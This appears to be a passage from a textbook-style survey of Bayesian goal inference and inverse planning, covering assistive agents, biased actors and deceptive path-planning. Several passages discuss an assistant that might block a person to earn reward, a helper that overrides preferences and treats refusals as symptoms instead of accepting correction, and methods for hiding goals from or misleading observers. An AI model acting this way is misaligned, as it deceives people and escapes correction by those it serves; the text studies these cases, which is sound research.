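People also ask for help, though often vaguely. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Tan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of someone who puts three plates on a table and says, "Could you get the forks and knives?" The request doesn't specify a number, but a listener can infer from the plates that the speaker wants three of each.

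The CLIPS system assumes that the person has a plan for both themselves and the helper, and sometimes mentions part of it in an instruction. For each possible goal, CLIPS calculates the probability of the person's actions and uses a language model to estimate the probability of the instruction given what the plan requires. It combines the two using Bayes' rule to infer how likely each goal is. The helper then takes the action with the lowest expected cost, which is the decision rule above with costs in place of utilities.

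The helper must not treat its own behaviour as evidence about the person's goal. The joint-plan model predicts the helper's actions as well as the person's, so if the helper has been standing still, naively applying Bayes' rule would raise the probability of goals that don't require help. CLIPS avoids this by updating only on the person's actions and words.

Tan and colleagues tested it on 30 gem-maze problems and 25 household tasks. The table shows the average probability each method gave the true goal and the length of the resulting plan relative to CLIPS's plan.

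| Evidence used | True goal, mazes | True goal, households | Plan length, mazes | Plan length, households |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions and words (CLIPS) | 0.74 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Words only | 0.55 | 0.37 | 1.26 | 1.33 |
| Actions only | 0.31 | 0.25 | 1.68 | 1.30 |
| Literal instruction | – | – | 1.55 | 1.48 |

One hundred people judged the maze problems. CLIPS's inferences about goals correlated at 0.93 with their average judgments, and its choices of how to help correlated at 0.96. GPT-4V's correlations were 0.10 and 0.11. In one maze, the person being helped asked for a red door to be unlocked, but there were two red doors. CLIPS chose the one that led to both of the gems the person might want.

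The problems favour a system that combines actions and words, because Tan and colleagues varied how much each reveals about the goal. The simulated person also followed the kind of joint plan that CLIPS assumes.

CLIPS doesn't plan to gather information, as Tan and colleagues acknowledge. Its rule scores every action as if the helper will know the goal from the next step on. In the door example, a rule like this would value watching at 3.52 instead of 3.02, however little the next step revealed. Asking a question would then score worse than waiting, because the rule assumes the helper will learn the goal either way and asking carries an added penalty. To value questions properly, the helper has to consider how each possible answer would change its beliefs.

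### Knowing a goal and caring about it

An accurate posterior is as useful to a rival as to a helper. Suppose a rival gains 4 by blocking the door the actor needs and loses 6 by blocking the wrong one. After the actor takes one step east, blocking A's door is worth 2.81 to the rival, and watching one more step before blocking is worth 3.02. The rival uses the same inference and arithmetic as a helper, and differs only in wanting the actor to fail.

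In *ToMCAT*, Sequeira, Sadhu and Gervasio (2025) extend ToMnet to predict the preferences of several teammates. They tested the system on cooperative cooking but note that its mechanisms would also work in competitive settings. *MindZero* warns that better inference about people's intentions could also be used for manipulation or surveillance.

In an assistance game, the assistant has a reason to help because it shares the person's reward. A small change to the reward can remove that reason. To make training easier, Laidlaw and colleagues tried rewarding an assistant only for the correct blocks it placed itself. They point out that this is no longer an assistance game and could be dangerous, because the assistant might gain by stopping the person from placing blocks so that it could place them itself. This could happen even if the assistant knew exactly which house the person wanted.

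### Actors with unfamiliar goals

A helper may fail someone with an unusual goal either because it doesn't recognise the goal or because it gives the goal too little weight. The two failures can look the same to an observer. Suppose an actor wants B. Opening B's door is worth 4 to the actor if B is the goal and −6 if it isn't, and takes the helper effort worth 1. One helper cares fully about the actor but thinks B has a probability of only 0.5, so it expects opening the door to be worth −1 to the actor and leaves it closed. A second helper is 90% sure of B, so it expects opening the door to be worth 3 to the actor, but it multiplies the actor's utility by 0.2. The result, 0.6, is less than the effort, so this helper doesn't open the door either.

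Telling both helpers the goal separates the two cases. The first now expects a benefit of 4 and opens the door, while the second counts the benefit as 0.8 and still does nothing. A helper could also fail because it is incompetent, so a full test also needs a familiar goal of equal difficulty. Puig and colleagues included part of such a test, a helper that knew the true goal. With its help, chores went about 2.3 times as fast as when the actor worked alone, which indicates how much help was possible when the helper didn't have to infer the goal.

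The experiments give little evidence about truly unfamiliar goals. AssistanceZero was tested on new houses from the same collection as its training houses. NOPA and MindZero worked in new apartments, but on the same kinds of chore. CLIPS started with a list of possible goals that included the true one. ToMCAT is designed to adapt to unknown teammates, but it describes each one by a different set of weights on the same features of the task, which leaves out teammates who care about other features.

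A harder test would train an assistant on houses and then pair it with someone who wants to build a bridge or clear the ground. AssistanceZero can represent these goals, since it predicts a block or empty space at every position, but after training on houses it would assign them very low probability. Even if it predicted the goal correctly, it might not help. AssistanceZero did just as well in tests when Laidlaw and colleagues turned off the search and let the network choose actions directly, so it can act without using its explicit prediction of the goal. Behavior learned from houses could therefore persist after the prediction had changed.

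An explicit planner is easier to check, because it adds any new goal to the same formula as the others and weights it by its probability. But the designer must still supply the utilities. If locking someone out of B reduces utility by 40 and the designer entered 6, the helper will open the wrong door too readily, even if its posterior over goals is correct.

### Whether to serve the preferences a helper infers

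Suppose Ana walks to get coffee every afternoon, sleeps badly and wishes she would stop drinking it. A helper that infers her preference from her walks will have the coffee waiting for her. The objection to this kind of help is that people's choices can be a poor guide to what is good for them, so a more accurate inference may only make the helper better at doing the wrong thing.

Part of the answer is that inverse planning can separate what someone wants from what she does. For example, a helper that infers someone is going to the fridge for milk can tell her it has run out. *GOMA* (2024) presents a household assistant that infers what a person is looking for and shares what it knows about those objects. This helps when someone is mistaken about a fact, but Ana isn't mistaken about any fact.

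Another reply is that the helper should serve the preferences Ana would have on reflection. Her behaviour may provide evidence of these. If she buys decaffeinated coffee for her home and asks a colleague to talk her out of the afternoon trip, the best explanation is that she also wants to drink less coffee. An observer can then infer two conflicting desires and estimate how strongly each affects her actions. But she wouldn't necessarily endorse the desire that affects them more, and Bayes' rule doesn't determine which desire should count for more.

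An actor's behaviour also doesn't show how she values options she has never had, so a helper that relies on her past choices will tend to give her more of what her circumstances have already allowed.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* argues that an assistant should follow standards suited to its role and agreed by the people it affects, instead of simply satisfying its user's preferences. A good doctor or teacher works roughly this way. However, someone has to settle those standards, and the assistant can't do that by watching the user.

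A helper that overrides people's preferences for their own good creates a different danger, because it may not accept correction. Ana can correct a mistake about her goal by refusing the coffee, but a helper with its own theory of what is good for her may treat her refusal as another sign of the problem it is trying to fix. This is a strong reason to let the actor stop or reverse the help, and to ask before doing anything she can't easily undo. Serving the inferred goal is usually reasonable for tasks like fetching plates or opening doors, since the actor can quickly see and correct a mistake. It is much harder to justify when the help shapes her habits, because the helper may already have changed what she wants by the time she objects.

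## When the actor is not rational in the way assumed

To help an actor achieve its goal, an observer must infer that goal correctly, and the inference depends on how the observer assumes the actor chooses. The softmax rule allows for random errors, but people also make consistent ones. They repeat a routine after it has stopped being useful, act on false beliefs, give in to temptation and fail to think far enough ahead. An observer using the softmax rule tends to mistake a consistent error for a preference, because the rule implies that an actor probably values an action it keeps choosing.

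Evans and colleagues give the example of someone who smokes every day, wishes she could quit and regrets each cigarette. A model might predict her behaviour very well and still be wrong about what she values.

### Expecting too few slips

Even if the actor's errors are random, the observer can misjudge how common they are. On the line with goal A to the east and goal B to the west, an actor who wants A will step west 38% of the time if its β is 0.25. An observer that assumes a β of 2 and sees one step west gives B a probability of 0.98, but the correct figure is 0.62. If such actors are equally likely to want either goal, this observer will be 98% sure of the goal after every first step and right only 62% of the time.

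Overconfidence also makes a helper act too soon. Suppose the door in the previous section's example leads to B, with the same payoffs of 4 for a right guess and −6 for a wrong one. After one step west, the overconfident helper values opening the door at 3.82, but it is worth only 0.22. The helper also thinks watching another step first would add only 0.04, but it would add 0.47.

More evidence corrects this kind of error. Over many journeys, the actor's steps towards A will outnumber its steps towards B, and an observer will settle on A whichever positive β it assumes. Assuming too low a β does less harm, since it only slows the observer down. An observer can also infer β along with the goal, as the inverse planner did in the infant tests. If the observer initially considers β values of 0.25 and 2 equally likely, one step west gives B a probability of 0.80.

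### Errors that repeat

If the actor's errors are consistent, more evidence makes the observer more confident in the wrong goal. Suppose someone swaps goals A and B while the actor isn't looking, and the actor, who wants A, walks west to where it used to be. After three steps, an observer who assumes that the actor saw the swap gives B a probability of 0.998 at β = 1. Lowering β to 0.25 reduces this to 0.82, but a second such walk raises it to 0.95, so a lower β only delays the wrong conclusion.

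Habits can also mislead an observer about an actor's goals. *Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind* (Gershman, Gerstenberg and colleagues, 2016) describes an experiment in which rats learned to press a lever for food, which the researcher then paired with illness. Moderately trained rats stopped pressing the lever, but extensively trained rats kept pressing it despite having the same reason to stop. An observer who assumed that both groups were planning would conclude that the extensively trained rats still wanted the food.

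Including an error in the forward model helps only if the actor really makes that error. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) gives the example of a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expecting it to take two weeks, but underestimates the work and finishes late. An observer who wrongly attributed the delay to impatience might infer that the student enjoys long nights of writing. A helper acting on that inference could delete the draft so that the student can enjoy writing it again.

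### Temptation and foresight

Evans and colleagues built a forward model that includes temptation and false beliefs. It uses *hyperbolic discounting*, which divides the value of a reward by 1 + kd, where d is the delay and k measures impatience. With k = 1 per day, $110 tomorrow feels like $55 now, so a person would rather take $100 today. If both payments are a month further away, the same person prefers to wait the extra day for $110, but her preference will reverse as the date approaches.

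Their model distinguishes *naive* actors, who don't expect this reversal, from *sophisticated* actors, who do. Suppose Alice is naive and Beth is sophisticated. Both value a donut at 10 and a meal at a vegetarian café at 24, with k = 1 per step. The short route to the café takes five steps and passes a donut shop after three. At the start, the café feels worth 24/6, or 4, and the donut 10/4, or 2.5, so Alice sets off for the café. At the donut shop, the donut feels worth 10 and the café only 8, so she goes in. Beth foresees this and takes a seven-step route that avoids the shop. By that route the café feels worth 3 at the start, which is still more than the donut's 2.5.

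An observer who knows k and the value of the donut can infer bounds on the café's value from the routes Alice and Beth take. If both always follow their current preferences, the café must be worth between 15 and 30 to Alice. Below 15 she would never have set out for it, and above 30 she would have walked past the donuts. Beth's detour narrows the range to 20–30, because a café worth less than 20 would not have justified the longer walk.

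In practice, the observer rarely knows k either, so the paper's model infers the actor's utilities, beliefs, impatience, noise and degree of foresight together. In the paper's version of Alice's walk, another branch of the donut chain is closer to her starting point. Her path is a poor one whether she wanted donuts or vegetables, so the model attributes it either to naive temptation or to a lot of noise. If Beth's path passes a closed noodle shop, another possible explanation is that she thought the shop was open.

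Evans and colleagues compared these inferences with people's. They told 120 participants that the actor knew the area and showed them earlier trips that suggested a preference for the café. These participants rated giving in to temptation as the best explanation of Alice's path and avoiding temptation as the best explanation of Beth's. Another 71 participants, who received no such background, wrote their own explanations and mentioned false beliefs and ordinary preferences more often than temptation. The model also ranked those explanations above temptation. Temptation explains the paths only if the utilities fall within a narrow range, as in the calculation above.

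In a third experiment, 50 people saw an actor choose donuts on two trips and the café on one. The model gave a probability of 0.59 that the actor preferred the café, and 54% of participants thought the actor did. That percentage is too close to half to show that people as a group favoured the café, but it suggests that they were not simply counting visits, which would have favoured donuts. A version of the model without temptation also favoured donuts.

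### Whether people attribute habits

An observer can allow for habit by adding a chance that the actor repeats an old action without planning. Suppose Bob keeps taking his usual way home after a shortcut opens that would save him four steps. The observer starts with a 20% chance that Bob likes the old route enough to take it regardless. If Bob otherwise plans with β = 1, he would miss the shortcut with probability 0.018, so the probability that he likes the old route rises to 0.93. If the observer also allows a 50% chance that Bob is walking out of habit, that probability rises only to 0.33.

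Gershman and colleagues tested whether people allow for habit when predicting what an agent will do. They showed 264 participants an agent who took the same route home either two or eight times, and then opened a shortcut. Most participants expected the agent to take it, 94% after two repetitions and 86% after eight. The drop could reflect an expectation of habit, but it might also reflect a belief that the agent had come to like the route. When another 51 participants answered questions that mentioned habits, they thought the agent was more likely to take the old route the longer he had been commuting. The effect nearly disappeared among 33 participants whose instructions did not mention habits.

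People expected habits more readily in smaller actions. In another scenario, a new employee hears that his office door will jam if he turns the knob counter-clockwise. Participants predicted which way he would turn it on a scale from 0 (definitely counter-clockwise) to 100 (definitely clockwise). The average was 83 if his doors at home opened clockwise and 41 if they opened counter-clockwise. For an employee with the counter-clockwise habit, the average was 33 if he acted at once and 64 if he hesitated first.

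When the employee jammed the door and trapped a colleague, 32 of 41 participants attributed this to habit if his action matched how his doors at home worked, and only one thought he had meant to do it. So people understand that a habitual action can be poor evidence of a goal, but they may apply this idea too rarely. In an earlier study of virtual mazes, most people overlooked half of the shortcuts after nine repetitions, far more than Gershman and colleagues' participants expected. An inverse planner that matches human judgments may therefore share people's tendency to mistake habits for plans.

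### Mistaken goals, plans and actions

In *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents*, an actor may briefly confuse its goal with a similar one, plan only a few steps ahead, or carry out an action it didn't intend. The observer infers the actor's goal with Sequential Inverse Plan Search, which follows the actor's partial plans.

In one example, someone trying to spell "pear" with lettered blocks stacks "paer" instead. People identified the goal as soon as the four letters were in the stack. The model also inferred "pear", but an observer using the softmax rule favoured "reap", because "paer" is fewer moves away from "reap" than from "pear".

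The researchers tested the model on 16 paths in the gem maze and 16 in the block game. After excluding participants who failed checks, they had 18 people in the maze experiment and 27 in the block experiment. The model's correlations with average human judgments were 0.87 and 0.86, higher overall than those of the softmax rule or of versions that left out one kind of mistake.

The advantage did not hold for every kind of mistake. Simpler models did slightly better on maze paths with only mistaken actions, and on block paths with mistaken plans or actions. Most of the bad plans in the block game took only one or two moves to undo, so the softmax rule could account for them as slips. The results show that people take the model's three kinds of mistake into account. They don't measure how often real actors make these mistakes, because the researchers designed the paths to contain them.

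### Why behaviour alone cannot separate goals from errors

Each of these models specifies in advance which kinds of error are possible. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that an observer cannot learn both the errors and the goals from behaviour without further assumptions, even with unlimited data.

"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" divides the actor into a reward function and a *planner*, a rule that turns any reward function into behaviour and contains all the actor's biases. Even an observer that knows what the actor would do in every situation knows only what the planner and the reward function produce together. It can't work out from this what either of them is, just as knowing the product of two numbers doesn't reveal the numbers.

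Next, they show that any reward function can fit if the observer may choose the planner freely. A planner that ignores the reward function and always produces the observed behaviour would be compatible with all of them. On the line, for example, three accounts predict exactly the same steps:

- The actor wants A and usually picks the better step (β = 1).
- The actor gains 1 from every step until it reaches A, so it would like to keep walking, but it usually picks the worse step (β = −1).
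- The actor wants nothing and simply has these odds of stepping east or west.

Watching the actor in more environments can resolve some of the ambiguity that remains when its decision rule is known, but it cannot rule out the reversed or empty account, because each can match the actor's behaviour in every environment.

Preferring the simplest account does not single out the sensible one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces a description. A program that produces a planner and a reward function needs only one more instruction, which applies the planner to the reward function, to produce the behaviour. No account can therefore be much shorter than the shortest description of the behaviour. The empty account adds almost nothing to that description, so it is close to the simplest possible. The reversed account adds little more than two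 minus signs to the sensible one.

The sensible account is more complex than the empty one. For example, it has to specify how much an irrelevant number affects what someone will pay for chocolate, and why the effect is smaller for wine. People also disagree about what counts as irrational, so the sensible account has to include judgements that the behaviour doesn't settle. If these details added 20 bits to the program, a prior that halves with every extra bit would make the sensible account about a million times less probable than the empty one. No observation could change those odds, because both accounts predict the same behaviour.

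Armstrong and Mindermann present this step as a conjecture, and it is the easiest one to doubt. The shortest description of a person's behavior may well be a statement of her goals and how she plans. The sensible account would then be about as simple as the empty one, so simplicity would not decide between them. Simplicity would still not rule out the reversed account, and a helper that acted on that account would do the opposite of what the person wants. Program length also depends on the programming language. One could design a language that makes the sensible account very short, but this would assume in advance that the sensible account is right.

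### What can break the tie

People infer one another's goals all the time and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share *normative assumptions* about what others want and what counts as reasonable behaviour, and that they didn't learn these from observation alone. An inverse planner can use similar assumptions. Requiring β to be positive rules out the reversed account, and listing only actors with goals rules out the empty one. The argument shows how much of the conclusion comes from the forward model, but it is no reason to abandon inverse planning. People can also agree and still share wrong assumptions, as the results on habits suggest.

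Another way to break the tie is to watch the actor pursue a goal the observer already knows. Suppose the observer asks the actor to go to A and sees 62 correct steps out of 100. The estimate for β is then ln(62/38)/2, or 0.24, which the observer can use when it doesn't know the goal. This method works only if the actor accepts the assigned goal and chooses in the same way when it pursues its own. Someone paid to reach A, for example, may concentrate harder than she would when pursuing her own goal.

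The observer could also ask the actor what it wants. The argument still applies, because speech is behaviour too, and an actor with reversed goals who always lied would give the same answers. But in ordinary life it is fairly safe to assume that people usually mean what they say. If the smoker says she wants to quit, she tells the observer something that another month of watching her smoke would not. Her answers are less reliable on the details. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people overlook their own biases and that the order of questions affects how they describe their values.

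Finally, an observer could examine how the actor reaches its decisions. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker player with a strong hand who calls a bet. She may want to win the money and judge from the cards that she is ahead, or she may want to flatter her opponent by losing and judge from his confident manner that she is behind. These two reward functions are exact opposites, but both lead her to call. Examining her reasoning would show which estimate she used, provided the observer could tell what each part of it meant.

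### Learning the errors from data

Shah and colleagues tested whether a program could learn an actor's planner instead of assuming one. They simulated 12 kinds of actor in 14-by-14 grids with a reward or penalty on seven squares. Six kinds always took the action that seemed best to them. One of these planned perfectly, and the other five were naive, sophisticated, short-sighted, or either overconfident or underconfident about where their moves would take them. The remaining six kinds were the same actors with softmax noise.

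The program was a neural network that took a map and a reward function and predicted behaviour. One version first learned the planner from 7,000 cases with known rewards, then inferred the rewards in 1,000 others. Another version had no known rewards, so it began by imitating a perfect planner, then adjusted the planner and the rewards together to fit the actor's behaviour. Both versions assumed that the actor plans the same way in every grid.

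The table shows how much of the maximum reward a perfect planner would collect by using the inferred rewards, averaged over the six actors of each type.

| How the observer models the planner | Actors without noise | Actors with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Network, assumes perfect planning | 87% | 47% |
| Network, assumes softmax | 75% | 85% |
| Network, learns from known rewards | 87% | 92% |
| Network, starts from perfect planning and adjusts | 87% | 86% |
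| Network, learns with no starting assumption | 3% | 3% |
| Exact calculation, assumes near-perfect planning | 96% | 48% |

The 3% is roughly what we would expect from Armstrong and Mindermann's argument. Because nothing favoured sensible planners, the network could fit the behaviour with rewards that had little to do with the true ones. Starting from the assumption that the actor plans well was enough to prevent this.

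Learning the planner worked best when the actors were noisy. When they were not, an exact calculation with a slightly wrong assumption beat every network, because the networks planned only approximately. Shah and colleagues conclude that observers will need to combine learning from data with existing knowledge of human biases.

The goals in this test may also have been too easy to infer despite the actors' biases. If an actor eventually reaches the best square and stays there, an observer can identify that square without understanding the route. All the actors were simulated, and real people's biases may differ between tasks. That would violate the assumption that lets the network learn from many grids, which is that an actor's biases stay the same from one grid to the next.

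### Which errors are harmless

An observer's forward model will never be exactly right, so it matters which errors change the conclusion. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) identify these errors for an observer with unlimited data. They call an error harmless in a strong sense if the inferred reward function still ranks every possible policy correctly, and in a weaker sense if it still identifies the best policies.

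For an observer who assumes the softmax rule, a wrong β is the only error in the decision rule that is harmless in the strong sense. Suppose again that the actor's β is 0.25 and the observer assumes 2, but the observer can now adjust the rewards freely. The actor takes the better step 62% of the time, so the observer concludes that this step is worth 0.25 more than the other, when the true difference is 2. Every inferred value shrinks by a factor of eight, so their order stays the same.

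The shrinkage can still matter to a helper that weighs the actor's benefit against something else, such as its own effort. If opening a door is worth 4 to the actor and takes the helper effort worth 1, the helper should open it, but it won't if it estimates the benefit at only 0.5.

In the weaker sense, the softmax observer can tolerate many more errors. It will identify the best policies as long as the actor takes every action sometimes and the best ones most often. Random slips of almost any kind meet this condition, but habits and temptations often don't. At the donut shop, for example, Alice will usually buy the donut, although the café is worth more than twice as much to her. If an observer assumes perfect optimisation, no error in its decision rule is harmless in either sense.

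Skalse and Abate also show that nearly all forward models need the right discount rate and the right account of how actions change the world. Suppose a reward loses 10% of its value to an actor for every step of delay. The actor takes a reward of 10 now over a reward of 15 five steps away, because the later reward is worth only 8.9 to it now. An observer who assumes that delay doesn't reduce a reward's value concludes that the later reward is worth less than 10, and would choose the wrong one for the actor if both were available immediately. This result concerns exact agreement with the actor's preferences. Skalse and Abate expect a slightly wrong discount rate to give roughly similar preferences, but they did not analyse that case.

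A small error in the forward model can matter more when the action is rare. Suppose someone would choose to touch a hot stove one time in 10,000. At β = 1, this implies that touching it is 9.2 units worse for her than leaving it alone. If she also brushes against it by accident one time in 100, an observer who treats every touch as a choice will infer a difference of only 4.6. An error of one percentage point has halved the inferred harm. The same error for a choice she makes half the time would change the inferred difference by only 0.04.

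### Actors who are still learning

An actor may also make fewer errors with practice. Suppose an actor on the line takes two steps west while its β is 0.25, then one step east after its β has risen to 2. An observer who knows about the improvement gives the last step eight times the weight of each earlier one and puts the probability of A at 0.95. An observer who assumes that β is always 1 puts it at 0.12.

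*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem mathematically for actors whose choices approach the softmax rule over time and for *no-regret* learners, whose average shortfall compared with the best fixed strategy shrinks towards zero. In each case, the paper proves guarantees for some methods of inferring the reward function, or shows that no guarantee is possible.

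### When a known bias helps the observer

A biased actor can reveal more about its preferences than a rational one, if the observer knows the bias. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives an example with two rewards near a hole. A rational actor keeps away from the hole whichever reward is larger, so its behaviour reveals nothing about which one it prefers. An optimistic actor takes the risk and heads for the larger reward.

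Suppose the rewards are worth 1 and 4, and going for either carries a 10% chance of falling and losing 100. The expected loss is 10, so a rational actor goes for neither. An optimist who thinks the chance of falling is 1% expects to lose only 1 and goes for the reward worth 4.

Beth's impatience is useful in the same way. If a perfectly patient person walked to the café, an observer would learn only that she preferred it to a donut. Beth's detour shows that she values the café two to three times as much as a donut, because the longer walk would not be worthwhile if she valued it less, and the donut would not tempt her away if she valued it more.

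The benefit depends on knowing the bias. An observer who thinks the optimist judges the risk correctly would see her walk towards the hole and conclude that the reward is worth more than 10 to her, when it is worth only 4.

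## When the actor knows it is being watched

Habits and false beliefs can mislead an observer by accident, but an actor who knows that someone is watching can also mislead on purpose or make an effort to be understood. Most of the forward models so far assume that the actor chooses a step for its effect on the world, not for what an observer will conclude from it. The exceptions are the models of game-show players who cared about their reputation and of people in assistance games who acted in ways that taught the robot their goal.

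An actor that cares what the observer concludes can do the inverse planning itself. It works out what the observer would infer from each action, then weighs the benefit of that inference against the drawbacks of the action.

### Acting to be understood

Alice, who wants one of three trophies, can sometimes make her goal clearer without taking a longer route. The gold trophy is to the east, the silver to the south and the bronze to the south-west. If she wants the bronze, she can start a shortest route by stepping either south or west. At β = 1 with equal priors, the observer gives bronze a probability of 0.35 after a step south and 0.70 after a step west. If Alice wants the observer to know her goal, she should start by going west. Robotics researchers call behaviour like this *legible*.

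Legibility usually takes extra effort. Persiani and Hellström's *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* measures this trade-off between legibility and effort. Their program uses an ordinary planner to generate up to 200 different plans that reach the true goal. After each step of a plan, it computes the observer's posterior and scores how close it comes to certainty about that goal. It then averages each plan's scores, subtracts a penalty γ for each action and picks the plan with the highest result.

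The table compares the chosen plans with the shortest ones in four of the nine problem sets. A value of 2 means the chosen plan has twice the legibility score or twice the length of the shortest one.

| Problem | Legibility, γ = 0 | Length, γ = 0 | Legibility, γ = 0.01 | Length, γ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Campus | 1.32 | 1.10 | 1.26 | 1.10 |
| Package delivery | 3.08 | 3.21 | 1.43 | 1.17 |
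| Block stacking | 2.44 | 6.24 | 1.24 | 2.54 |
| Computer intrusion | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Without a penalty, the program sometimes adds loops of actions that only signal the goal, which makes the block-stacking plans six times as long. In the intrusion problems, it found no plan more legible than the most efficient one. The legibility scores come from a simulated observer, and Persiani and Hellström leave tests with people to future work.

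A legible plan also has to fit what the observer believes about the situation. In one example, a robot searches a building while its commander follows it on a map that shows no obstacles. A detour around rubble might look to the commander like a turn towards another room. The robot therefore judges its route by how it would look on the commander's map, and takes a harder path over some obstacles to avoid heading towards the wrong rooms.

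*Acting as Inverse Inverse Planning* tested legible behaviour on people. Its program searches for animations that will lead an inverse planner to a chosen conclusion, such as that the robot is helping the cheese. The researchers showed 98 people these animations, mixed with others in which both characters pursued their goals efficiently. When the robot was meant to be helping, 73% of viewers recognised this in the optimised animations and 6% in the ordinary ones. For hindering, the figures were 62% and 29%. An efficient helper can be hard to recognise because it does nothing when the cheese doesn't need help.

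The same program can create false impressions. Given a different target, it produced a robot that seems to help the cheese towards its goal, then keeps pushing and traps it against a wall. It also animated a hopping, lamp-like figure that drags a light box uphill as if it were heavy. Of 35 viewers, 95.7% thought this box was heavier than an equally light one that the figure pulled normally, and 68.6% thought it was heavier than a box that weighed five times as much. This experiment misled viewers about the box's weight, not the figure's goal, and nobody had told them that the figure might be pretending.

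### Choosing a route that hides the destination

In *Deceptive Path-Planning*, Masters and Sardina (2017) imagine a convoy taking an important passenger to one of five places while an enemy tries to work out which. The convoy can *dissimulate*, or hide the real goal, by taking a route that fits several destinations equally well. It can also *simulate*, or show a false goal, by heading for a decoy. The *last deceptive point* is the last place on the route where the enemy does not think the real goal is the most likely one.

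Their observer looks only at where the actor is now. It favours the goal for which the remaining distance has fallen most, or risen least, since the start. Let a be the distance from the start to the real goal, b the distance from the start to the decoy, and c the distance between the two goals. At a point between the goals that is r from the real one, the observer is undecided if:

r − a = (c − r) − b, so r = (c + a − b) / 2

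If both goals are 10 steps from the start and 12 steps apart, r is 6, so the actor can get within 6 steps of its real goal before the observer favours that goal. With several decoys, the smallest r sets the limit. On the line with goals A and B, r is 3, which is the distance from A to the starting square, so an actor heading for A gives itself away as soon as it goes east of that square.

Masters and Sardina generated routes for 50 problems, each with four possible destinations, on maps from video games. The table shows how many routes were still deceptive at two points before the limit, beyond which no route can deceive this observer.

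| Route | Average length | Deceptive halfway to the limit | Deceptive just before the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 215.9 | 40% | 12% |
| To the decoy, then the real goal | 375.2 | 100% | 100% |
| Through the chosen last deceptive point | 245.2 | 76% | 74% |
| The same, avoiding revealing squares | 248.7 | 100% | 100% |

The best routes hid the destination for as long as possible and were only 15% longer than the shortest ones, so an observer can't expect a deceiver to take a much longer route. Visiting the decoy added 74% to the shortest distance. It would also alert a human observer when the convoy didn't stop there, though not an observer that considers only the convoy's current position.

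People disguise their routes in many ways. Masters and Sardina cite a 2006 study in which Jian and colleagues asked people to draw a path to a goal without revealing the goal to someone watching. The drawings showed 38 recognisable strategies, including heading straight for a decoy. An observer who wants to allow for deception may therefore need to consider many different strategies.

Masters and Sardina assume that the observer doesn't expect deception, which they consider reasonable for a first encounter. *Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer* (2026) studies repeated encounters with an observer that can learn.

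### What a step is worth when some actors deceive

The simplest defence is to add deception to the list of hypotheses. Take the actor on the line at β = 1, with A to the east, B to the west and even priors. Suppose that a proportion q of actors are deceivers, who open as if they sought the other goal. The probability that an actor who wants B steps west is then:

P(west | B) = (1 − q) × 0.881 + q × 0.119

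After one step west, a trusting observer gives B a probability of 0.881. If 10% of actors deceive, the correct probability is 0.805. If half do, it is 0.5, and the step is not evidence for either goal. If 90% do, the step is evidence for A.

Even if only 10% of actors are deceivers, watching more steps may not settle which goal an actor has. After two steps west, a trusting observer is 98% sure of B, but if a deceiver would keep up the pretence for both steps, the probability of B is only 88.6%. It can't rise above 90% while the pretence lasts, because a deceiver who wants A moves exactly like an honest actor who wants B. For the same reason, the probability that this actor is a deceiver stays at 10%.

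### Levels of reasoning

These calculations treat q as fixed, but a deceiver's best choice depends on how suspicious the observer is. The observer's best interpretation depends in turn on what the deceiver will do. Researchers often break this circle by giving each agent a level:

- A level-0 actor ignores the observer and pursues its goal.
- A level-1 observer assumes a level-0 actor and infers its goal by ordinary inverse planning.
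- A level-2 actor predicts that inference and exploits it.
- A level-3 observer assumes a level-2 actor, and so on.

An *interactive POMDP* (I-POMDP) turns this into a planning problem in which the agent is uncertain about the state of the world and about another agent's goals and beliefs. *MuMA-ToM* (2024) uses I-POMDPs to model social interactions. Its level-1 agent has beliefs about the world, the other agent's goal and the other agent's belief about the world. At higher levels, the agent also considers what the other agent believes about it.

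*Monte Carlo Planning method estimates planning horizons during interactive social exchange* (2015) points out that each agent's problem is then an ordinary POMDP, though a large one, so existing algorithms can solve it. An agent usually can't alter another's model directly, an assumption that *Active Deception using Factored Interactive POMDPs to Recognize Cyber Attacker's Intent* (2020) makes explicit. A deceiver can therefore influence that model only through what the other agent observes.

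Each extra level multiplies the work by the number of models the agent considers. With 10 models, a level-2 actor has to solve 10 planning problems, a level-3 observer 100 and a level-4 actor 1,000. People probably use only the lower levels. According to the 2015 paper, the theory behind these levels holds that people stop reasoning after very few steps on many tasks, with an average of about 1.5. The Bayesian Reciprocator avoided the regress by assuming that all players had seen the same events.

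### A buyer who hides what she likes

Alon, Schulz and colleagues (2023), in *A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences*, simulated the levels in a game between a buyer and a seller. It has three stages:

1. The buyer walks to an apple or an orange and eats it. She gains what the fruit is worth to her, minus 1 for each step.
2. The seller, who saw the choice and knows the distances but not her tastes, sets a price for each fruit.
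3. The buyer buys one of the fruits at the set price, and the seller keeps the money.

The values of the two fruits to the buyer add up to 10, as do their distances and their prices. The seller starts with a uniform prior over the buyer's tastes. Each agent assumes that the other is exactly one level below it. (The paper counts from −1, so its "ToM(1)" buyer is at level 2.)

The level-0 buyer treats the two choices separately. With r for the value of the apple and d for its distance, the probability that she walks to the apple is:

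P(apple) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2β(r − d)))

The 2 appears because the orange is worth less to the buyer when the apple is worth more. This buyer's choices reflect her real preferences, so the level-1 seller can infer those preferences from them. If she walks eight steps to the apple, he infers that it is worth at least about 8 to her and prices it just below that.

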